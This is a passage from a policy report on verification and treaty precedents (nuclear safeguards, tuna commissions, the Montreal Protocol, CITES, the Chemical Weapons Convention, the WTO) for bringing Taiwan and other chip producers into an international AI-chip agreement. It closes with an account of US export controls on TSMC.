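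The inspectors have a good reason to be thorough, because a secret bomb in the neighboring country would threaten their own country first. But outsiders could not rely on this alone, because the two governments might overlook each other's violations to avoid a quarrel, or even cheat together. The IAEA therefore checks ABACC's work. Similarly, both the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, inspect European Union countries (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024*).

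The four-party agreement, INFCIRC/435, sets out how this works. The text is in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991). Several of its rules would be useful in a chip agreement:

- **Coverage.** Safeguards apply to all nuclear material in both countries, including material that either government controls abroad.
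- **Independent checks.** The IAEA must make its own measurements, but it should take account of how well the joint system works and avoid duplicating ABACC's inspections.
- **Secrets.** A government can require the IAEA to study sensitive designs on its premises or ABACC's, without taking copies away. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to any other state.
- **Inspectors.** The two governments can object to individual inspectors, but if repeated objections would impede inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board.
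- **Enforcement.** The Board can demand urgent action even while the parties are arguing over what the agreement means. If the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone into weapons, the Board can report this to the UN Security Council.

Article 13 lets either country remove nuclear material from the normal procedures while using it to power a submarine. The country must tell the IAEA how much material is involved but need not reveal classified information about the vessel. Brazil, which is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, could therefore accept comprehensive safeguards without abandoning the project.

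No outside government rewarded Argentina and Brazil for this arrangement as the United States rewarded France for its cooperation. The main benefit for each country was reassurance about its neighbour. Both also had a commercial reason to accept inspections, because nuclear exporters were starting to demand comprehensive safeguards. West Germany, which supplied both countries, announced in 1990 that it would require such safeguards for new contracts, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992. Since June 2011 the group has treated the four-party agreement as politically equivalent to the Additional Protocol, according to Cyber Policy Portal. Neither country has accepted that protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

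The inspections began before either government was ready to join the treaty, and they could continue once it joined. In 1997 Argentina and the IAEA exchanged letters that linked the existing agreement to Argentina's new duties under the NPT (IAEA, *Accord du 13 décembre 1991 entre la République argentine*, 1997). A chip producer undecided about an AI agreement could likewise accept inspections first and join later.

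Two chip producers might also inspect each other. South Korean inspectors could visit Micron's memory plant in Hiroshima, for example, while Japanese inspectors visited SK Hynix in Icheon. Each side would have a commercial reason to report cheating, since a rival that secretly exceeded a production limit would be taking its customers. But each would have an equally strong reason to copy what it saw. Chip companies mainly fear losing their technology, which worried Argentina and Brazil less than each other's weapons did. Letting inspectors study a design only on site would give little protection if they could remember the important details. Inspectors from a country without a memory industry would be safer, though they might be less able to recognise a violation.

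### India's partial inspections and its exemption

India tested its first nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters tightened their rules, and from 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group required comprehensive safeguards, which India could not accept without opening its weapons programme to inspectors. India could still build reactors, but it had little uranium of its own to run them.

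Sanctions did not change India's position. The United States and several other countries imposed them after India carried out five more nuclear tests in 1998. India's economy grew by 6.6 percent the following year, compared with 4.8 percent before, and the United States had dropped its sanctions by the end of 2001.

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed on a different approach. India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards, accept an Additional Protocol and continue its pause in nuclear testing. It would also tighten its export controls and follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines without being a member. In return, the United States would change its law and ask the group to exempt India from the rule requiring comprehensive safeguards.

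The order of the steps protected both sides. The IAEA's Board approved an inspection agreement (INFCIRC/754) on 1 August 2008, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted the exemption on 6 September. The US Congress then approved the bilateral cooperation agreement. India did not sign the inspection agreement until February 2009, after it had gained access to foreign fuel.

India decided which of its nuclear facilities to classify as civil. Its plan listed 14 of the 22 power reactors it had in operation or under construction. It left out the other eight and the fast breeder programme, which can produce large amounts of plutonium. The agreement lets IAEA inspectors check the listed facilities, but their findings do not cover the rest of India's nuclear programme.

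The terms for ending the arrangement are less clear. India accepted permanent safeguards on the listed facilities, but the agreement's preamble says India may take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop. It does not define these measures, and critics feared that India might use the phrase to remove reactors from inspection. American law provides for nuclear cooperation to end if India tests another weapon.

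India has benefited from the deal. By April 2026 it was importing fuel for 16 reactors, and its nuclear generating capacity had risen from about 4 gigawatts in 2007 to 8.8 gigawatts.

### Whether the exemption rewarded staying outside

Critics of the exemption argued that it was unfair to the countries that had joined the NPT. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had given up their nuclear weapons or their ambitions to build them, and had opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, in return for normal nuclear trade. India got most of the same trade while keeping its bombs and eight uninspected reactors. Governments have less reason to join a treaty or stay in it if they can get its benefits without accepting its limits.

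Critics also warned that imported uranium would help India's weapons programme even if none of it went into a bomb, because each tonne of foreign fuel used in a civil reactor would free a tonne of Indian uranium for military use.

Supporters replied that India would never have joined the treaty on the terms available. Because it had not tested a device before 1967, it would have had to disarm to join, and more than 30 years of trade restrictions had not persuaded it to do so. In their view, the realistic alternative to partial inspections was fewer inspections. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the IAEA, supported the deal because it would bring India closer to the system that the treaty's members had built.

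In response to the point about uranium, Ashley Tellis, an adviser to the American negotiators, calculated that India's eight uninspected reactors could produce 12,135 to 13,370 kilograms of plutonium if India ran them to make weapons material. At six kilograms per weapon, that would be enough for 2,023 to 2,228 bombs, far more than any Indian analyst had proposed. He concluded that a shortage of uranium was limiting India's electricity supply but not its arsenal.

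Tellis's calculation shows that India had enough uranium for a large arsenal. But some of its power reactors were running below capacity in 2008 for lack of fuel, so any uranium used for weapons would have meant less electricity. The exemption removed that tradeoff, even if India had no plans to take advantage of the change.

The fear that others would imitate India's deal has proved partly right. No party has left the NPT to seek a similar deal. But China agreed to supply Pakistan with two more reactors, and the United States objected that this went beyond what the suppliers' rules allowed. Pakistan has also sought its own exemption. India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and China has blocked it, partly on the grounds that India is not a party to the NPT.

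The objection is weaker for Taiwan than for other chip producers. An exemption for the Netherlands would reward a government that could have joined an AI agreement but refused. Exempting Taiwan would not weaken its incentive to join, because other governments would not let it join anyway. The parties could avoid encouraging others to refuse by limiting the exemption to governments that are unable to join.

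Dividing facilities into inspected and uninspected ones, as India did, would also work badly for chips. If South Korea opened some of its HBM lines to inspectors and kept others closed, a customer that wanted to avoid the limits could buy from the closed lines. The nuclear suppliers accepted this gap in India's inspections because India already had nuclear weapons and would keep them with or without a deal. A gap of the same size could defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

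### Israel, Pakistan and missile controls

Israel and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons and remain outside the NPT, but neither has an exemption like India's. Both accept item-specific safeguards. IAEA inspectors visit a research reactor that the United States supplied to Israel, but not the reactor at Dimona, which experts believe produced the plutonium for Israel's weapons. In Pakistan, they visit imported power reactors but not the plants that make weapons material. These safeguards let exporters show that their goods are not being misused, but they do little to restrain the buyer.

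Governments can also adopt an export group's rules without joining it. Seven governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it invites all countries to follow its guidelines on missile exports. Israel began following them in the early 1990s. India promised to follow them as part of its nuclear deal and became a member in 2016.

US law gives governments a reason to make this promise. It exempts some exports from missile sanctions if the exporting country is a member of the regime or controls its exports under an understanding with the United States. A declaration alone does not qualify. An AI agreement could similarly offer easier trade only to outside states that had agreed on specific rules with at least one party.

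China's record shows why the parties would also need to check that outside states keep their promises. Washington lifted missile sanctions on China in 1992 after Beijing promised in writing to follow the regime's guidelines. It imposed new sanctions in 1993 after concluding that China had sent missile technology to Pakistan. The two governments disagreed about what the guidelines covered, and the regime had no inspectors to establish the facts.

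### What the cases can and cannot explain

In these cases, what each government wanted to protect explains the scope of inspections better than the size of the reward does. Argentina and Brazil opened all their nuclear material to inspection for rather modest benefits. They had no weapons to hide and could keep their enrichment plants and Brazil's submarine project. India obtained a major change in world trade rules but opened only part of its programme. It had an arsenal and left the facilities that supported it off its civil list. If the same holds for chips, South Korea might accept inspectors in every memory plant as long as it did not have to accept a cap on sales.

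The inspectors also differed in ways that suited each case. Argentina and Brazil each trusted their own inspectors to watch the other, and the IAEA reassured other countries. India would probably not have accepted Pakistani inspectors on any terms. In France's case, the IAEA could inspect exported items under safeguards, such as the plant for Pakistan, but nobody checked France's decisions about what to sell and to whom, so other governments had to judge its promise by its sales.

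But these cases cannot establish what caused the outcomes, because too much else was changing. Argentina and Brazil had become democracies and were building closer economic ties. France changed its policy under a president who wanted better relations with Washington, and joined the treaty after the Cold War had ended. The United States courted India partly as a counterweight to China. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* reviews four attempts in the 1970s to stop countries from making nuclear fuel. It finds mixed results and concludes that underlying trends often mattered more than American diplomacy.

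These cases are also a biased sample, because historians and treaty designers study governments that eventually made some kind of arrangement and pay less attention to offers that went nowhere. Comparing outsiders only with each other also doesn't show what membership would have achieved, and members did not always comply. Iraq was a party to the NPT when it hid its weapons programme from inspectors.

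France may be the most relevant case for chip-producing states, even though it made the weakest promise. Argentina, Brazil and India wanted to buy nuclear goods, so exporters could offer them trade in exchange for inspections. France sold nuclear goods, as the Netherlands and South Korea now sell chip technology, so Washington had to find something else that France wanted.

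## Cases from fisheries, ozone, wildlife and chemical weapons treaties

Taiwan has one of the world's largest deep-sea fishing fleets. Around 1990 it also used large amounts of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its traditional pharmacies were an important market for rhinoceros horn. International limits on tuna catches, ozone-depleting chemicals and wildlife trade would have worked badly without Taiwan, just as limits on AI chips would work badly without TSMC.

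Governments dealt with Taiwan differently in each field. The differences help to show how much China's membership matters.

### Fishing entities

A catch limit on the high seas fails if one large fleet ignores it. Regional commissions set these limits, often under treaties that only states can join. Governments got around this problem in the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which covers tuna and other fish that migrate across the high seas, by extending it to "fishing entities" whose vessels fish there. The term, which in practice means Taiwan, describes an activity and leaves open whether the entity is a state.

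The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), which manages the world's largest tuna fishery, uses the term "fishing entity" to give Taiwan almost the position of a party. Negotiators adopted the commission's convention in Honolulu on 4 September 2000, together with a separate document for Taiwan, the *Chinese Taipei Arrangement*. In it, the conference invites Taiwan to take part "as a fishing entity", and Taiwan declares that it intends to be bound by the convention's rules once it has met its own legal requirements.

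Taiwan's representative signed the arrangement the next day. On 2 November 2004 Taipei told New Zealand, the depositary, that it had met those requirements and agreed to be bound, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention for the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*. This written notice was not an accession, but it gave Taiwan the members' duties and a part in the commission's decisions. If Taiwan and a member cannot settle a dispute, either can take it to binding arbitration, so Taiwan does not need access to a court for states.

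The instrument resembles the written acceptance that the Vienna Convention requires from a third state, except that it also gave Taiwan a say in the rules. Governments have since reused it. Taipei Times (2013) reported that Taiwan's representative in Seoul signed a similar instrument that year for the new North Pacific fisheries commission, and that Taiwan's legislature then had to approve it.

China took part in the Pacific negotiations and is a member of the commission, so it has accepted an arrangement that binds Taiwan directly. The terms made this easier by using the name Chinese Taipei and keeping Taiwan off the list of contracting parties.

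The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), which China has not joined, created an "Extended Commission" that includes Taiwan and does most of the practical work. Taiwan joined the Extended Commission in 2002 and agreed to catch no more than 1,140 tonnes a year. It exceeded its limit by 158 tonnes in 2004, so its 2005 limit fell by the same amount, to 982 tonnes, according to a report on Taiwan's fishery published by the CCSBT.

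Taiwan has a much weaker position in the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, which is part of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In 2005 the commission required its members and cooperating governments to hold their catches of bigeye tuna at recent levels. It resolved only to "request" that "Taiwan, Province of China" limit its catch to 35,000 tonnes. If the Coalition Technical Body in the MIRI draft agreement were set up inside the UN system, it might also only be able to make requests of Taiwan.

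Taiwan has also accepted inspections at sea without any commission. In 1991 AIT and the Coordination Council for North American Affairs, as TECRO was then called, agreed on rules for Taiwanese vessels fishing the North Pacific with driftnets, which also killed dolphins and seabirds. A compendium from the US Marine Mammal Commission contains the text. Enforcement officers could inspect the driftnet vessels and the transport ships that served them, but had to leave at once if they found no violation. The arrangement, in which China had no part, ran until June 1992. It shows that AIT and its counterpart can agree on inspections of private companies' property.

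### The 2006 cut to Taiwan's bigeye quota

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) gives Taiwan the status of a cooperating non-party. A government with this status promises to follow the commission's rules and reports its catches. It receives catch limits but has no vote, and the commission can revoke the status of a government that breaks the rules.

In 2004 the commission found that Taiwanese vessels were catching too much bigeye tuna in the Atlantic and "laundering" some of it, which usually meant reporting fish as the catch of another vessel or another ocean. It asked Taipei to correct this. A year later it judged that Taipei had done too little, and ICCAT (2005) imposed a special regime for 2006:

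- **Catch.** Taiwan could take 4,600 tonnes of Atlantic bigeye. Its earlier quota was 14,900 tonnes, according to Lee (2007), in *On the conservation and management of Highly Migratory Species*, so this was a cut of 69 percent.
- **Vessels.** Fifteen vessels could fish for bigeye, with a quota of 220 tonnes each. Another 60 could catch up to 1,300 tonnes between them while fishing for albacore. All other Taiwanese vessels lost their authorisation to fish in the area.
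- **Monitoring.** The 15 vessels had to carry observers at all times and report their catch every day. They also had to call every three months at Cape Town or Las Palmas, where Taiwanese and local officials would inspect them.
- **Fleet.** Taiwan had already promised to scrap 120 large vessels from its whole fleet. The commission raised this to at least 160 by the end of 2006.

If Taiwan failed to comply, the commission would decide on trade restrictions at its next annual meeting. Taiwan's longline owners had reason to worry because they sold much of their bigeye to Japan, a commission member.

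Taiwan's director of deep-sea fisheries told American officials that the sanctions were too severe. The officials urged Taiwan to stay in the commission and try to meet its demands, according to a leaked US cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. In September 2006 William Hogarth, a senior American fisheries official who then chaired the commission, visited Taipei to discuss Taiwan's progress. Another cable published by Scoop records that Taiwan cited the vessels it had scrapped and the observers it had placed on others.

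Two months later ICCAT (2006) noted "with satisfaction" that Taiwan had met the conditions. The commission restored the full quota and allowed 64 vessels, though Taiwan sent out only 49 at first, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Taiwan Regains ICCAT Fishing Quota* (2006). The commission also relaxed the inspection rules. But it still wanted a programme for inspecting Taiwan's foreign-flagged vessels, according to the copy of the cable on Scoop.

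This episode is good evidence that pressure can improve compliance. Taiwan's legal status and China's membership were the same in 2006 as in 2004, but the consequences of breaking the rules had changed, and Taiwan's conduct changed within a year.

The improvement had limits. In October 2015 the European Union formally warned Taiwan that it could lose access to the European fish market for doing too little against illegal fishing. Taiwan passed a stricter law on distant-water fishing in 2016, and the EU withdrew the warning in 2019. Foreign flags remained a problem because an owner could profit from a vessel that another government was responsible for controlling. A chip company could similarly move production to a third country that had not joined the agreement.

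The tuna commission also had an advantage that an AI coalition would lack, because Japan could buy bigeye from other fleets if it stopped buying from Taiwan.

### The ozone layer and the word "State"

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These chemicals include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans, and to clean electronic parts, while halons went into fire extinguishers. The negotiators feared that factories would move to countries outside the treaty, so they restricted trade with those countries.

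*Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, required each party to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons from "any State not party to this Protocol" starting in January 1990, and exports to such states starting in January 1993. The parties later banned imports of some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They also considered banning goods made using the chemicals but not containing them, which would have badly hurt electronics exporters. They dropped the idea in 1993 because CFCs used in cleaning leave no trace in the finished product.

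Under the compliance exemption in Article 4(8), parties may trade with a state outside the protocol if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the limits and the trade rules, and if it has submitted data to show this. In early 1993 Britain's Global Atmosphere Division explained that, for the next round of bans, a non-party had until 31 March to notify the treaty's secretariat that it was complying and to send its data.

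Taiwan was an obvious candidate, but both the ban and the exemption refer to a "State". According to British government papers from 1993, the European Commission considered Taiwan a non-party because the European regulation implementing the protocol said "non-parties", without the word "State". Britain preferred another reading, which the United States already used. According to *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), a Foreign Office letter to a British diplomat in Brussels, Taiwan was not a state, so it could not be a "State not party" and the trade ban did not apply to it.

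Britain had commercial reasons to prefer this reading. Hong Kong, then a British territory, traded CFCs with Taiwan, and British companies owned plants there. Barrett (1993), in *Montreal Protocol*, gave the Foreign Office's legal advice. She considered the reading legitimate but "rather literal", and noted that it did not fully fit the protocol's environmental aims. But under the alternative reading, Taiwan would be subject to the ban, and if the parties could not agree on how to exempt it, the ban might be impossible to lift, however well Taiwan behaved.

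At the parties' meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, Britain sounded out other governments about ways to apply the Montreal Protocol to Taiwan without recognising it as a state. The parties could have taken a formal decision or reached an informal understanding. Taiwan then raised the matter in public, which ended any immediate hope that China would agree.

China could not have vetoed a decision on Taiwan's position. Hogwood (1993), in *Montreal Protocol*, told her Foreign Office colleagues that the parties could settle it by a two-thirds vote. She thought they would not try, because nobody wanted to risk the withdrawal of China, whose participation British environment officials called "the jewel in the crown". China's use of CFCs was growing quickly, so its withdrawal would have harmed the ozone layer far more than leaving Taiwan's position unclear.

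Britain also had an argument from trade law. Taiwan was applying to join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, which barred its members from discriminating against one another. In *Montreal Protocol* (1993), a letter from the Department of Trade and Industry to the Foreign Office, the trade official Ian Fletcher supported the reading that kept trade open. He warned that if Taiwan followed the protocol's limits and Europe banned the trade anyway, Europe would probably break its GATT obligations. If Taiwan did not follow the limits, he thought governments could still restrict trade under GATT's exception for protecting life and health, but they would be acting on their own authority and not under the protocol.

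Britain asked the European Commission and other member states to accept its view. Barrett noted that by June 1993 the Commission's new draft regulation used "any State not party" in most of the relevant articles. The parties had designed a ban with an exemption for good conduct, but on this reading neither applied to Taiwan.

Taiwan followed the limits anyway. *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances (ODS)* (2024) describes the steps it took:

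- In 1989, the year the protocol took effect, the government set up a working group of several ministries.
- It reduced the consumption of halons to zero from 1994 and of CFCs from 1996.
- It cut the use of HCFCs, a less harmful group of substitutes, in stages to 0.5 percent of the baseline in 2020, and must end it by 2030.

OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) shows that these were the protocol's deadlines for developed countries. South Korea, which joined in 1992, was allowed the later deadlines for developing countries, and its use of the main CFCs and halons was 15 percent higher in 1994 than in 1986. Taiwan, as a non-member, therefore cut faster than a comparable member had to.

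Taiwan has been less strict with HFCs, which replaced many of the older chemicals. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they do warm the climate. Taiwan's draft rules of November 2023 would cut consumption by 80 percent by 2045. That is the schedule the protocol sets for most developing countries, while developed countries must cut by 85 percent by 2036. Nobody assigned Taiwan to either group, so it could choose the easier schedule. An AI agreement could prevent this by specifying the limits for each outside producer.

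Taiwan's figures come from its own government's records, which no treaty body has been responsible for checking. The reductions are still plausible because the main exporting countries were closing their CFC plants during the same years.

Taiwan's reasons for complying are hard to establish. The trade rules probably helped at first, since nobody knew in 1989 that they would not apply. Similar concerns affected South Korea, which exported electronics worth $13.5 billion that year, and the OECD considers the threat to those exports one reason the country joined. But South Korea could also expect money and technical help, and large companies had made clear they were abandoning the chemicals. The OECD concluded that nobody could separate the effects of these factors. Taiwan could not expect money from the protocol's fund, but its exporters faced the same change in technology.

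Substitutes for CFCs were also cheaper than companies had predicted, and some manufacturers saved money by switching. AI chips have no harmless substitute, so compliance would cost TSMC much more than it cost those companies.

### Sanctions over rhinoceros horn and tiger bone

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) requires a shipment of a protected species to have documents from the exporting country and, for the most endangered species, from the importing country too. Article X lets parties accept comparable documents from a state outside the convention. Taiwan, which cannot join, issues its own CITES-style permits.

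Permits did not stop smuggling. In the early 1990s conservation groups documented a trade in rhinoceros horn and tiger bone in Taiwan, where people used them in traditional medicine. In September 1993 the US government certified that Taiwan and China were undermining the convention. It acted under the Pelly Amendment, which lets the president restrict imports from a country after such a finding. The convention's standing committee also encouraged its members to consider trade measures.

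In April 1994 President Clinton announced a ban on imports of wildlife products from Taiwan, and it took effect in August. These were the first sanctions the United States had imposed under the Pelly Amendment. The ban covered goods such as reptile-leather shoes and coral jewellery, worth roughly $20 million to $25 million a year, or about a thousandth of Taiwan's exports to the United States.

Taiwan's legislature amended the Wildlife Conservation Law in October 1994, raising prison terms and fines for illegal trade and tightening the rules on importing, selling and keeping protected species. Taiwan also stepped up enforcement. Clinton lifted the ban at the end of June 1995, less than a year after it began.

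The speed of the change suggests that even small sanctions can work if they embarrass a government that cares about its reputation. However, Taiwan had begun to tighten its controls before the ban, so the sanctions may only have hastened a change that was already coming. Taiwan did amend its law, but the effect on smuggling is hard to measure because nobody had reliable figures for how much horn and bone smugglers brought in before or after the amendment.

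The United States had made the same finding against China but did not impose sanctions on it. The administration said that Beijing had made more progress, and it also had much more at stake in its relations with China, whose normal trade terms it was deciding whether to renew in the same months. The case shows that the United States could enforce a treaty's rules against Taiwan even though the treaty body had no agreement with Taipei. It also shows that such enforcement may depend on how easily the target can retaliate.

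### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. It bans chemical weapons and requires inspections of factories that make certain industrial chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The convention sorts the chemicals into three schedules, and the limits on trade with outsiders depend on the schedule:

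| Schedule | Typical chemicals | Trade with a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nerve agents and others with hardly any civilian use | Banned from the start |
| 2 | Ingredients of weapons with some industrial uses, such as thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics | Allowed if the recipient state certifies peaceful use |

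The rules gave Taiwan's large chemical industry a reason to want some form of recognition from the OPCW. Taipei has said that it follows the convention and has offered to accept inspections, but no OPCW inspection arrangement with Taiwan has followed. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that Taiwan claims to adhere to several treaties it cannot join.

One obstacle is the convention's text, which has no term like "fishing entity". It lets the OPCW make agreements with states and international organisations, but its inspection arrangements are only with states that are parties. It also has no exemption for non-parties that comply, so the ban on Schedule 2 trade would still have applied to Taiwan even if the OPCW had inspected every chemical plant there and found nothing wrong. The MIRI draft agreement lacks such an exemption too.

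China was an original party, and its view of Taiwan's status meant that any inspections there should go through Beijing, which Taipei would not accept. China has no veto in the OPCW, where a two-thirds majority can decide most matters if consensus fails. But other governments would have had to outvote it, as they would have over CFCs, and they had little reason to try because Schedule 2 chemicals are a small part of the chemical trade and few governments feared that Taiwan was making chemical weapons.

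The nuclear safeguards in Taiwan grew out of the United States' right to inspect what it had supplied, but no government had a similar right to inspect Taiwan's chemical plants.

Taiwan's export control list covers the chemicals, but it only limits what Taiwanese companies may sell and does not let outsiders check what they make.

### Full membership as a customs territory

Taiwan could join the WTO because of a rule that dates from colonial times. The GATT allowed for territories such as Hong Kong that ran their own trade policy without being independent. The WTO's founding agreement kept the rule by opening membership to any state or "separate customs territory" with full autonomy in its external trade.

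Taiwan applied to the GATT in January 1990. In September 1992 the GATT's council agreed to examine the application, on the understanding that China would join first. China's negotiations took another nine years. Ministers in Doha approved the two memberships a day apart in November 2001. China became a member on 11 December and Taiwan on 1 January 2002.

As a full member, Taiwan can vote and bring cases against other members, rights that it lacks in the other bodies. It has brought a case against Canada, for example, over duties on steel pipe. Other members can also bring cases against Taiwan, which makes its promises easier to enforce than a declaration of adherence.

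China accepted this because it was also negotiating its own entry and because the order of entry supported its claim to seniority. Taiwan also had much to offer, since other members wanted it to lower its tariffs. If the drafters of an AI agreement copied the formula, they would need China's consent before the text was final, because China would have less reason to agree once it had a seat and a veto.

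### How much China's membership explains

The IAEA could make a nuclear safeguards arrangement with Taiwan because China was outside the agency at the time, while the OPCW could not because China was a member from the start. This explanation only partly fits the other cases.

| Body or treaty | China's position | What Taiwan obtained |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Outside until 1984 | Inspections, which continued after China joined |
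| Southern bluefin commission | Not a member | A seat in the Extended Commission |
| GATT and WTO | Outside until December 2001 | Full membership, after China |
| Pacific tuna commission | Took part in the negotiations | A binding written instrument and a part in decisions |
| Atlantic tuna commission | Member since 1996 | Catch limits without a vote |
| Indian Ocean commission | Member since 1998 | Requests to limit its catch |
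| CITES | Party since 1981 | No formal arrangement |
| Montreal Protocol | Party since 1991 | No certification |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Original party | No inspection arrangement |

The three bodies that China had not yet joined, or never joined, all found a way to include Taiwan. The results were usually worse where China was already a member. But China's absence can't be the whole explanation, because China took part in negotiating the Pacific tuna commission's arrangement for Taiwan.

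China also had influence over agreements it had not joined. It joined the Montreal Protocol four years after governments agreed the text, and it was still outside the GATT when it secured an understanding that it would enter before Taiwan. In both cases other governments wanted China to join and were willing to accommodate it.

The wording of each treaty may explain more. Taiwan obtained a binding role where negotiators included a term that did not require statehood or created a separate body for Taiwan. It obtained much less where the text provided only for states and the parties would have had to reopen the question of Taiwan's role later. This favours settling Taiwan's position in the original text of an AI agreement. However, the wording is not an independent cause. Negotiators could include "fishing entities" partly because China did not block the term, so its presence in a treaty may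 only show that China had already consented.

China's own interests are another possible explanation. China has a large tuna fleet that competes with Taiwan's, so it benefits if the same limits bind both. It had no comparable interest in OPCW inspections in Taiwan. The chip case is closer to the tuna case, because if China accepted limits on its own AI industry, it would want inspectors in TSMC's plants and might tolerate an unusual legal form to get them there.

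These cases cannot show which factor matters most, because American pressure, commercial interest and China's consent were often present or absent together. In the Pacific, the United States wanted Taiwan's fleet under control, Taiwan wanted access to the fish, and China agreed. In the chemical weapons case, China was opposed, little trade was at stake, and the United States did not press hard for an arrangement. The Atlantic quota cut isolates the effect of pressure better than the other cases, but the non-party involved had already agreed to cooperate.

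None of the cases combines strong Chinese opposition with a treaty that could not work without Taiwan. The Montreal Protocol comes closest, but its other parties needed China more than Taiwan and chose China, whereas an agreement on AI chips would need both.

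## Present practice: how Taiwan's chip exports are already controlled

No multilateral treaty limits what TSMC may sell, but since 2020 the company has turned away some very large customers, mainly because American export law applies to its plants in Taiwan whether or not Taiwan's government agrees. Taiwan also has its own export controls, and in 2026 it promised the United States that it would bring them closer to American ones.

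The instruments bind different actors:

| Instrument | Who is bound | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Direct Product Rule (US) | Companies anywhere that make certain goods with American technology | In force |
| Foundry due-diligence rule (US) | Chip manufacturers and packaging companies | In force, tightened in November |
| Foreign Trade Act (Taiwan) | Exporters in Taiwan | In force, with AI servers still to be added |
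| Agreement on Reciprocal Trade | Taipei and Washington, through their representative offices | Signed in February, probably not yet in force |
| Joint statement on Pax Silica | Nobody, legally | Signed in January |

### One order under the Foreign Direct Product Rule

The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US export licensing to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it. Suppose that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, asked TSMC to make an AI processor on its five-nanometre line in Tainan. The rule would apply in five steps:

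1. **Production.** US export law would not normally cover a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan. The rule covers it if the plant uses equipment that is itself the product of certain American technology or software. Every advanced fab does, because it needs machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.
2. **Customer.** Huawei has been on BIS's Entity List, a register of restricted foreign organisations, since 2019, and a footnote to its entry triggers the rule. TSMC is caught if it knows, or has reason to know, that Huawei is a party to the sale.
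3. **Legal effect.** US law now treats the chip much like an American export. TSMC needs a licence from BIS to deliver it, even if Huawei's agent collects it in Taiwan.
4. **Licence.** BIS would start from a presumption of denial for an AI processor, so TSMC would have to refuse the order.
5. **Penalty.** If TSMC shipped anyway, BIS could fine it up to twice the value of the sale, and executives who broke the rule deliberately could go to prison. BIS could also bar the company from buying American goods, which would be worse for TSMC than a fine because its fabs need American spare parts and servicing.

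The government in Taipei has no part in any of these steps.

The rule also covers AI chips for Chinese customers who are not on the Entity List. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. It restricts data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. TSMC would need a licence to send a chip like that to China or to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere.

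TSMC has obeyed the rule at some cost. When BIS first applied it to Huawei in May 2020, TSMC stopped accepting new orders from the company, and it ended shipments that September. By most accounts, Huawei had brought in about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019.

### The dies that reached Huawei

The controls are weakest at the second step, because TSMC may not know who its customer is buying for. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a logic die made by TSMC. By then TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

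In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the American investigation. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's design, and that most had probably gone to Huawei.

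This was a serious failure. TSMC knew how many dies it had delivered and to whom, but it had to rely on what Sophgo told it about their use. An outside laboratory, not an inspector, discovered the failure when it happened to open the finished product, after Huawei had obtained the dies.

### The foundry rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with a due-diligence rule for foundries, the companies that make chips to other companies' designs. The rule reverses the burden of proof by requiring a foundry to presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is a restricted AI chip, whatever the customer says.

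The presumption can be overcome if BIS has approved the designer, or if the designer is from a trusted country and gives the foundry detailed information about its business, which the foundry reports to BIS. Otherwise the foundry, or a packaging company on BIS's approved list, can confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The packager can check this because it sees how many dies go into each package. Under this rule, a written assurance would not have been enough for Sophgo to have its dies delivered unpackaged.

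BIS tightened the rule on 16 November 2026, and the changes took effect three days later. Taiwan's economics ministry described them in a statement reported in 聯合新聞網's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026). An approved fab or packager can no longer use the exemption if the chip's designer is in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A designer in Singapore therefore appears to need a licence before TSMC can make its networking chip, even if the chip has far fewer than 30 billion transistors.

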